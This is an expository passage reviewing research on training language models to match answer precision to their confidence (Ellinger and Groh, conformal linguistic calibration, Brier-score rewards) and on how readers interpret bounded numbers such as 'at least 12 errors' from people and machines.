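Fine-tuning improved the three smaller models on both kinds of question. Their scores beat the best fixed level in all six cases, but only three differences are clearly larger than chance (Ministral on dates, and LFM and Qwen on places). On dates, the fine-tuned LFM would have scored at least as well by never giving an answer more precise than a century.

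The fixed level also shows how much correct information the original answers contained. When Ellinger and Groh cut Ministral's dates down to the year, the share of correct answers rose from 38% to 75%, because many of the wrong dates were in the right year.

A model can score higher after training while giving far fewer useful answers. On questions about places, Ministral's share of correct answers fell from 44% to 32%. The published scores imply that its share of wrong answers fell from 56% to 6% and that it left about 62% of the questions unanswered. Without a penalty for wrong answers, the original model would have scored 44 and the fine-tuned one 11. The claim that training improved this model therefore depends on assuming that a wrong birthplace does as much harm as a correct city does good.

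### Why Gemma gained less

Fine-tuning raised Gemma's score on dates by 18 points, but the score stayed well below the best fixed level. Its score on places fell slightly, which could be due to chance. For places, prompting Gemma to give broader answers worked much better than fine-tuning.

The threshold of 16 matching answers out of 20 may have been too low for Gemma, which repeats itself so consistently. On the held-out data used to choose settings, Gemma's training targets for dates scored 26 with that threshold and 36 when all 20 answers had to agree. The stricter rule still left targets for 86% of the questions. Ellinger and Groh used one threshold for all models and did not retrain Gemma with another, so their results don't show how much the stricter rule would have helped.

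Ellinger and Groh also tested the models on four kinds of GRANOLA-EQ question that were not in the training data, such as who wrote a book or who owns a company. Gemma's accuracy rose from 25% to 36%, but the trained model often gave a wrong answer where the original had declined to answer. Ellinger and Groh prefer a refusal to a wrong answer, so by their rule the original Gemma did better.

For the other three models, the fine-tuned answers were preferable more often than the original ones. Accuracy rose by 25 to 33 percentage points, but part of the increase comes from broader answers, which are easier to get right because the grader accepts any true description. For example, when asked who wrote the *Henriade*, the original LFM named Jean Racine, while the fine-tuned model answered "a French author", which is correct because Voltaire wrote it.

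To see how much such answers add, Ellinger and Groh compared the models' answers with empty replies such as "written by an author", which they counted as always correct. For counts, the equivalent is "at least 1". The empty replies won more often than they lost against every model, both before and after training. But training increased the share of answers that were both correct and more informative than the empty reply, from 7% to 33% for LFM and from 25% to 32% for Gemma.

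### Coarser answers at low confidence

A model could also raise its score by becoming vaguer about everything. Ellinger and Groh therefore tested whether the fine-tuned models gave coarser answers mainly where the original models had been unsure. They measured each original model's confidence by the average log-probability of the tokens in its answer, then compared the quarter of questions with the lowest confidence to the quarter with the highest.

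Training was more likely to make a model's answer coarser at low confidence than at high confidence. This held for all four models on all three datasets, whether a second model or a combination of automatic measures compared the answers. The odds of a coarser answer were about 11 times as high at low confidence for Qwen on GRANOLA-EQ, but only 1.3 times as high for LFM on SimpleQA.

The researchers controlled for the detail and length of the original answers, because low-confidence answers might have started out more detailed and so had more room to become coarser. Every ratio stayed above 1, and 20 of 24 remained statistically significant. The four exceptions all came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

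There is therefore stronger evidence that models can learn to match the detail of an answer to their confidence than that doing so makes them more useful. The evidence comes from questions about dates, places, people and organizations, and none of the training taught a model to give a lower bound on a count.

### How many "I don't know" examples to include

Ellinger and Groh also varied the training data for LFM, which shows directly how the examples influence the choice between answering and holding back. They gave the "I don't know" examples no weight, half weight or full weight compared with the others. On the development questions about dates, the results were:

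| Weight of "I don't know" examples | Correct answers | Score × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 1.4 |
| Half | 64% | 8.3 |
| Full | 53% | 6.3 |

Without the "I don't know" examples, the model gave the most correct answers but had the lowest score, because it also gave more wrong ones. A developer who judged the model by accuracy would have an incentive to remove these examples, which is the kind of incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe.

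Ellinger and Groh also separated the effect of the target values from that of extra training. They trained one copy of LFM on its single most probable answers, rewritten in the same style, and another on the values that its sampled answers shared. Accuracy on dates fell from 14% to 13% in the first copy and rose to 58% in the second, so the gain came from training on the shared values.

### Weakening a claim until it is reliable enough

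Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, make answers less specific without relying on a fixed list of levels such as day, month and year. They treat a claim as the set of possibilities it leaves open. For the question of which US city is largest, "Los Angeles" leaves open one answer, "a coastal city" leaves open many, and declining to answer leaves open all of them.

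Their method builds a series of weaker and weaker claims for each question:

1. Sample many answers from the model and group those that mean the same thing.
2. Start with the most common answer.
3. Add the other answers step by step, beginning with those closest in meaning to the ones already included.
4. At each step, have a language model write a claim that covers the included answers and rules out the rest.

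The order in which the method adds answers affects how easily a claim can describe the group. If a model most often dates Brexit to 2020 and sometimes to 2016 or 2019, the method adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 is more common, because "2019 or 2020" is easier to turn into a natural claim than "2016 or 2020". Jiang and colleagues found that they had to present the answers as the beliefs of someone who makes mistakes, because otherwise the model writing the claims tended to ignore answers it recognized as false.

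The developer then has to decide how far to weaken the claims. The method tries several settings on questions with known answers and keeps a setting only if a statistical test shows that its error rate is below the chosen limit. Suppose the limit is 10% and there are 500 test questions. A setting that produces 35 false claims probably meets the limit, because a true error rate of 10% would produce 35 or fewer only a little over 1% of the time. A setting that produces 45 false claims has an observed error rate of 9%, but the method would reject it because a true error rate of 10% would produce 45 or fewer about 25% of the time.

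As with the ranges corrected by conformal prediction, this guarantee holds only on average and only for similar questions.

Jiang and colleagues report that their approach lets a model with 7 billion parameters answer a difficult set of factual questions more accurately than GPT-4o. They also trained a model to rewrite claims in more general terms. But they deliberately chose not to penalize general answers when measuring accuracy, so weakening a claim can raise the score but not lower it. The comparison shows that the smaller model can make more reliable statements, but not whether readers would find them more useful.

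With numbers, the method could also produce the wrong kind of bound. Suppose the assistant with 20 unread pages gives the total as 12 nine times, 15 five times, 18 four times and 10 twice. Starting from 12, the method would add 10 and then 15, because those numbers are closest. It could then produce the claim "at most 15", which covers 10, 12 and 15 but rules out 18, even though nothing the assistant has read supports an upper limit. The final test might reject such claims if they were false often enough, but it wouldn't lead the method to write "at least 12" instead.

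### Rewarding stated confidence

Both of these methods change the content of an answer. A developer can instead use reinforcement learning to reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. Kalai and colleagues note that models are often well calibrated after pretraining but may lose that calibration when they are later trained for other goals. A reward based only on whether answers are right gives a model no incentive to report its uncertainty accurately.

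A standard remedy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let q be the confidence that the model states. A reward can combine the two:

reward = c − (q − c)²

If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest when the model states a confidence of q = p. For the total of 18, which has a 16% chance of being correct, stating 16% confidence gives an expected reward of about 0.03, while stating 90% lowers it to about −0.52.

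An honest model's expected reward is p², so it should choose the answer most likely to be correct. Users want the same answer when the model must give an exact total. If the model can also give bounds, "at least 12" and "at least 1" are both certain to be true, and both earn the maximum reward of 1. The reward makes stated confidence honest, but it gives the model no reason to choose the more informative bound. Multiplying the credit for a correct answer by its information gain, as Ellinger and Groh's score does, would reward "at least 12" more than "at least 1".

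A reward for faithful wording has a different weakness. If an assistant never sees the last 20 pages but answers "12" in every sample, the reward would reinforce a confident "12".

Confidence words such as "probably" also don't show which part of an answer is in doubt. In Ellinger and Groh's example, "probably March 10, 1879", the doubt could be about the day, the month or the year. They suggest that the model drop the details it can't support and hedge what remains. For a count, "probably at least 12" gives a lower bound instead of an exact number and hedges that bound.

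### Setting the value of "at least 12"

To train a model to give bounds, a developer would have to decide how much information a bound contains. The developer could apply Ellinger and Groh's formula to counts, but the result depends heavily on the starting assumptions.

Suppose a document's total is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99. "At least 12" leaves 88 of the 100 possibilities, for a gain of 0.03, and "at least 1" has a gain of 0.002. The range "12 to 21" leaves ten possibilities, so its gain is 0.5. Given the 92% chance that this range contains the total, its expected score is 0.37. Training on this score would strongly favour the range, even though its upper limit depends on a guess about the unread pages.

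In practice, totals are rarely equally likely. If only one document in ten had 12 or more errors, learning that this one does would be as informative as narrowing 100 equally likely totals to ten, and "at least 12" would also have a gain of 0.5. "At least 12" would then score higher than "12 to 21" if the developer gave the range no extra credit for its upper limit, because the bound is certain and the range isn't. A fair comparison would have to calculate both gains from the same starting probabilities. Ellinger and Groh acknowledge that their score assumes equal probabilities and a fixed penalty for errors, and so ignores how the value of information varies with the situation.

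The best form of answer also depends on what the user needs it for. If a user asks only whether there are more than ten errors, "at least 12" is as useful as the exact total. Someone estimating how long the corrections will take also needs an upper limit, so a range would be more useful.

### Training examples for unfinished counts

The method of sampling 20 answers would need to change to produce bounds. In the earlier example, where the 20 samples were divided among 12, 13 and 15, no exact total would have the 16 matching samples needed to pass, and the highest lower bound that would pass is "at least 12". Ellinger and Groh didn't test lower bounds as targets, and their scoring couldn't evaluate answers that offered conflicting alternatives, such as "either A or B".

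Even with that change, if the samples all left out the same pages, they would agree on 12, and the training example would teach the model to give an exact total for an unfinished count.

A developer could avoid this by basing the examples on what the assistant has read. The audit documents with planted errors could also provide training data. The target answer would be "12" when the assistant has read the whole document, and "at least 12", with the reason, when some pages won't open.

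Both kinds of document should appear in similar numbers and with the same totals. If the bounds came mostly with long documents or high counts, the model could learn to write "at least" whenever a document is long or a count is high, whether or not it had finished reading. As in the audit, some of the documents the assistant didn't finish reading should have no errors on the unread pages, so that the target depends on what the assistant could inspect, not on whether 12 is the right total.

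## How readers interpret bounded numbers from people and from machines

Training an assistant to write "at least 12" for an unfinished count helps only if readers understand the phrase. It literally means 12 or more, but readers also infer how high the total probably is and whether it is a lot.

### What a limit suggests about size

Suppose a product costs between $100 and $150, depending on the shop. "More than $100" makes it sound expensive and "less than $150" makes it sound affordable, although the second number is higher. Teigen (2022) uses this example in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review of research on how people interpret uncertain statements, and counts "at least" among the phrases that point upwards. So "at least 12 errors" may suggest that a document is in a bad state, even if 12 is not many for 60 pages.

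"At least 12 errors" probably suggests only mildly that the speaker wants to alarm, because speakers normally use lower limits. *Framing of imprecise quantities* (Halberg and Teigen, 2009) found in three studies that "more than", "over" and "minimum" are generally more frequent than "less than", "under" and "maximum", and that people consider them more appropriate in a wide range of contexts. Part of the reason is that a larger count includes every smaller one, so someone who has found 14 errors has also found 12. An upper limit comes across as a denial that the quantity got that far, and speakers prefer it for amounts that can seem small. "Fewer than 20 errors" is therefore a clearer sign of wanting to reassure than "at least 12" is of wanting to alarm.

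Limits on probabilities have a similar effect. Hohle and Teigen (2018), in *More than 50% or Less than 70% Chance*, ran three experiments with climate forecasts that gave either an "over X%" or an "under Y%" chance. People explained the "over" forecasts with reasons why the event might happen, and more often explained the "under" forecasts with reasons why it might not. In one item that Teigen describes, a glacier had an "over 30%" or an "under 50%" chance of shrinking to half its size. A 40% chance fits both descriptions, but people mostly explained the first with reasons for melting and the second with reasons for the melting to slow down.

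Participants also took the limits as hints about what the forecaster believed and whether the chance was rising or falling. If counts work the same way, a user who hears "at least 12 errors" about a second draft might think the number has gone up since the first draft.

### How far above the bound

Teigen argues that people expect the true value to lie fairly close to a stated limit. If a climate scientist predicts warming of "at least 1.5 degrees", listeners should expect something like 1.7, because a scientist who expected much more would have named a higher limit. Teigen takes this reasoning from Grice and presents it as an argument, not a measured result.

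Hesse and Benz (2020), in *Scalar bounds and expected values of comparatively modified numerals*, studied how people interpret "more than" and "fewer than" followed by a number. They showed short dialogues and stories to 1,270 American adults, who estimated the range of possible values and the most likely one. For "more than 20", the most likely value was typically about 25. For almost every multiple of ten from 30 to 200, it was about 10 above the stated number, such as 60 for "more than 50" and 210 for "more than 200". Hesse and Benz had already published some of the study's figures in their paper on the estate-agent program.

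The researchers conclude that the gap grows with the number's order of magnitude, much as people's rough sense of quantity becomes less exact for larger amounts. The published excerpt stops at 200, which is too low to show much growth. The researchers also limit their claim to cases where readers have little other information. Readers who know how long films usually last will use that knowledge when told that one ran for "more than 90 minutes".

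By this pattern, a reader of "at least 12 errors" would guess a total a few errors higher. In experiments that Teigen summarizes, people estimating a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the distance between two cities, gave narrower ranges with minimum and maximum values than with "more than" and "less than". For ticket prices, which vary, the ranges with minimum and maximum values were wider. The number of errors in a finished document is fixed, so "at least" might bring the reader's guess even closer to 12.

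### An upper limit that nobody stated

Cummins (2014), in *Numerical expressions, implicatures and imagined prior context*, tested "at least". He took sentences from a large collection of British texts, replaced some of the round numbers with other numbers, such as 58 or 77, and showed the sentences to 31 people without the surrounding text. For a sentence about "more than 70 volumes", participants rated how likely it was that the speaker thought the actual number was below 80, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). They also rated two explanations for the speaker's choice of number.

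| Wording | The speaker has an upper limit in mind | The number is a convenient approximation | The number itself matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At least", round number | 3.37 | 3.90 | 3.10 |
| "At least", other number | 3.27 | 3.21 | 3.27 |
| "More than", round number | 3.46 | 4.08 | 2.98 |
| "More than", other number | 3.63 | 3.29 | 3.11 |
| "More than" one, two, three or four | 2.02 | 3.29 | 3.58 |

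For "at least", the average rating for an upper limit was only a little above the midpoint, and individual ratings varied widely. Evidently, only some readers inferred a limit that the speaker hadn't stated.

The low rating for small numbers is partly due to the question. The limit Cummins proposed for "more than two" leaves only one possibility, exactly three, and a speaker who meant three could have said so. Cummins mentions this explanation but suggests another, that readers assume a small number is there for a reason. Across the sentences, the more strongly readers thought the number itself mattered, the less they inferred an upper limit (a correlation of −0.67). The small numbers are at the extreme on both ratings, so they probably account for much of the correlation.

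A listener can infer little from the absence of a higher number if something other than the total determined which number the speaker used. For example, an assistant tallying items in a document may say 12 because its count stood at 12 when it reached the last page it could read, without estimating whether 15 would describe the whole document better. A reader who doesn't know this may take 12 for a rough estimate of the total and guess 13 or 14, even though the tally gives no reason to expect a total near 12.

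Researchers disagree about whether round numbers affect how people interpret a bound. Carcassi (2022), in *Heavy Tails and the Shape of Modified Numerals*, cites earlier work in which "more than 10" seems to suggest "not more than 20" but not "not more than 13", perhaps because 20 is rounder. Hesse and Benz found that whether the stated number was round was not crucial. In Cummins's ratings for "at least", round and other numbers differed by only a tenth of a point on the question of an upper limit, so it may not matter much that 12 isn't round.

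### When "certain" sounds like "at least"

Readers can also infer a lower bound that a sentence doesn't state. For example, they can take "It is certain that Henry made four errors" to mean that he made at least four. *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?* (Teigen and Juanchich, 2024) uses this example and compares plain statements with "certain" ones in nine studies with 2,784 participants.

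In the first three studies, participants compared two speakers. For example, Alfred says the distance to one town is 50 miles, and Bruno says he is certain the distance to another is 50 miles. Participants chose the speaker who seemed more confident or more trustworthy. Depending on the item, some or all of them also said whether each speaker meant at least, at most, around or exactly that number. The last column comes from the published counts.

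| Estimate and wording | Plain version understood as "at least" | "Certain" version understood as "at least" | Chose the "certain" speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, "I am certain" (Study 1) | 10% | 3% | 42% |
| Distance, "I am certain" (Study 2) | 4% | 3% | 42% |
| Distance, "it is certain" (Study 3) | 2% | 10% | 42% |
| Sea level, "it is certain" (Study 2) | 16% | 31% | 66% |
| Sea level, "I am certain" (Study 3) | 13% | 28% | 41% |
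| Range of an aircraft, "it is certain" (Study 3) | 16% | 32% | 49% |

Calling an estimate "certain" roughly doubled the share of "at least" readings for sea level and for how far an aircraft can fly without refuelling, both of which can continue past the stated value. There was little or no increase for distances between towns, which are fixed. Even in the strongest case, about two thirds of participants did not read the "certain" estimate as a lower bound. The difference was more striking in a problem with 600 lives at risk. Most people took "200 lives will be saved" to mean exactly 200, whereas "it is certain that 200 will be saved" could mean anything from 200 to 600.

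Claiming certainty didn't generally make a speaker more convincing either. In the first three studies, the "certain" speaker was clearly more convincing only twice, when a climate scientist predicted a rise in sea level and when a political scientist predicted the winner of an election. Both said "it is certain", and both lost their advantage when the wording changed to "I am certain". *The two faces of probability* (Teigen, 2025) suggests that mentioning certainty hints that somebody has doubts and turns a fact into a judgment. Participants in these three studies saw the two versions side by side, which may have drawn their attention to the word "certain". The later studies avoided this by showing each version to different people.

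An assistant that has read all 60 pages and found 12 errors may therefore do best to write "12". "I am certain there are 12" could sound less exact and less reliable. Models also use words like "certain" so inconsistently that they would be a poor signal of confidence.

### Forgiving a speaker who admitted doubt

In the first two studies, some participants were given a version in which Bruno was not certain. Of these, 94% in one study and 99% in the other found Alfred more confident. But when participants learned that both men were wrong by ten miles, they rated Bruno more favorably. In the first study, he averaged 5.28 and Alfred 2.26 on a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely right).

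That result is open to question because "I am not certain that the distance is 50 miles" can mean that Bruno doubts the figure of 50, in which case he was right. In the second study, he said he thought it was 50 miles but wasn't certain, and the gap narrowed to 4.47 against 2.67. Readers still forgave a hedged mistake more easily than an unhedged one, though they rated the speaker's confidence lower.

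Bruno gave a single number and added a phrase about his own doubt. A range or a bound expresses the uncertainty in the quantity itself, and readers may respond to it differently. Teigen and Juanchich cite an experiment in which expressing uncertainty in words reduced people's trust in an estimate but not in its source. But for weather forecasts and climate projections, Teigen cites work by Joslyn and LeClerc in which people trusted a range more than a single figure.

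The wording of the question can also reverse the result. In an early experiment by Teigen, people found a precise estimate more believable than a wider range that contained it. But when he asked a second group which of the two they would be more sceptical about, they also chose the precise estimate. In 2022, he wrote that nobody knew whether people trust one-sided limits such as "at least 1.5 degrees" more or less than a complete range.

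The speakers in these experiments were people or forecasters, so applying the results to AI assistants is an inference. A study of bounds would also need to measure more than trust, because a user might trust an assistant a little less for writing "at least 12" and still tell a colleague that there are 12 errors. It would need to record the total that users write down or act on, since a test with phrases such as "I'm not sure" can't show how users interpret a limit.

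### When a computer supplies the number

Readers draw conclusions from "at least 12" because they assume somebody chose those words. Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, tested whether people still read meaning into a number's form when a machine supplies it. They told 112 people that a DVD drive sold for either $30 or $29.75 and asked what the retailer had paid for it. Half were told the price came from a major retailer. The others picked three online shops, saw a message about fetching data, and were then shown the average price that a program had supposedly calculated.

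| Source | Price shown | Average estimate of the retailer's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | $30 | $21.80 |
| Retailer | $29.75 | $25.05 |
| Program | $30 | $22.40 |
| Program | $29.75 | $21.65 |

Estimates stayed closer to the price when it was precise, but only if it came from the retailer. Zhang and Schwarz conclude that people expect a human speaker to have a reason for being precise but don't expect this of an automated procedure.

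However, the comparison changed both the speaker and how the number was produced. The program reported an average of three prices, and averages tend not to be round numbers, whoever calculates them. If a shop assistant had averaged the same prices by hand, the customer would have learned just as little about anyone's intentions from $29.75. The experiment therefore shows that people ignore precision that arithmetic explains, but it is less clear that they ignore it because a computer is involved.

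A second experiment separated the effect of a number from the effect of its precision. Participants learned that the basketball player ranked fifth for shooting accuracy had scored on either 50% or 50.2% of his attempts. Their estimates for the player ranked eighth were 41.0% with the round figure and 47.3% with the precise one, but the precision made no reliable difference for the player ranked 108th. The figure itself still affected estimates for the 108th player. In a follow-up, people who knew the fifth player's figure estimated about 33% for the 108th, while people without it estimated 42%.

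Even a reader who thinks an assistant means nothing by its choice of words may guess a total too close to 12 after seeing that number in the assistant's bound. This is only a possibility, because Zhang and Schwarz didn't test bounds.

Conversational assistants also differ from a price-averaging program in ways that could bring back the inferences people draw from human speakers. An assistant answers the user's own question in full sentences and can explain its wording if asked. It could have written "12", "about 12" or "12 so far", so the user has a reason to wonder why it wrote "at least 12". Users can draw these inferences even if the assistant has no intentions, as long as they treat its wording as a choice.

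Hesse and Benz's estate-agent program offers some indirect support. The program held a written conversation, and on average people leaned towards calling its "more than 1 mile" misleading when the distance was 1.7 miles. They would be unlikely to do so if they saw the phrase as mere program output. But the program played a human estate agent, and the experiment did not compare it with a real one, so people may have been judging the human agent they imagined.

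A better test would avoid the problem with the averaged price by keeping the document and the number the same and varying only the wording and the source. Each participant would see "12", "about 12" or "at least 12" from a proofreader, an AI assistant or a script that searches for misspelled words, and then estimate the total number of errors. If the wording changed the estimates equally for the proofreader and the assistant but not for the script, participants would be treating the assistant as a speaker.

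### Three ways to understand "at least 12 errors"

A user who has asked for the total and received only "at least 12 errors" might understand it in one of three ways.

**There are exactly 12.** Little supports this conclusion, although 12 remains possible. According to Teigen, people count an outcome exactly at the edge of a forecast range as correctly predicted, so a user who later found that the total was 12 would probably not feel misled. A user could also arrive at 12 by copying the number and dropping the "at least".

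One possible reading is that **there are a few more than 12**. The guesses people made after "more than" support this reading, as does Teigen's argument that a speaker with a much higher figure in mind would have named a higher limit. Cummins's ratings support it only weakly for "at least".

Readers may take a bounded number to mean that the total is unknown and could be much higher. In experiments on ignorance inferences, people who had asked "how many" tended to conclude that the speaker didn't know. Cummins also found that readers are less inclined to assume an upper limit when the number seems to have been mentioned for a reason.

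The last two readings can occur together, since a user may realize that the assistant doesn't know the total and still guess 14. The user's reading affects how much time they set aside for corrections. If each correction takes five minutes, a user who expects 12 errors sets aside 60 minutes and one who expects 14 sets aside 70. If errors continue at the rate found on the first 40 pages, there are 18 and the work takes 90 minutes.

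If the assistant says "I checked 40 of 60 pages", the user can tell which reading of "at least 12" fits, because they know that the 12 errors came from those 40 pages and that the other 20 could contain more. The next table assumes, as before, that errors occur independently and at the same rate on the unread pages. In every row, the assistant has found 12 errors and could truthfully say "at least 12".

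| Pages checked | Expected total | Exactly 12 | 13 or 14 | 15 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 of 60 | 12.4 | 66% | 33% | 1% |
| 50 of 60 | 14.4 | 9% | 48% | 43% |
| 40 of 60 | 18 | 0.2% | 6% | 94% |

With 58 pages checked, a user who writes down 12 errors will usually be right. With 50 checked, 13 or 14 is a reasonable guess, though the total is almost as likely to be higher. With 40 checked, both guesses are nearly always wrong, and a user who assumes "a few more than 12", as they would in ordinary conversation, will plan for too few errors.

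The page count also helps a user who sees the assistant as a program, like one that averages prices, rather than as a speaker. A user who believes "40 of 60 pages" can tell that a third of the document wasn't covered without considering why the assistant chose those words, as they would have to with "at least". Some users won't do the arithmetic, so the assistant can add that the same rate would give about 18 errors in all.
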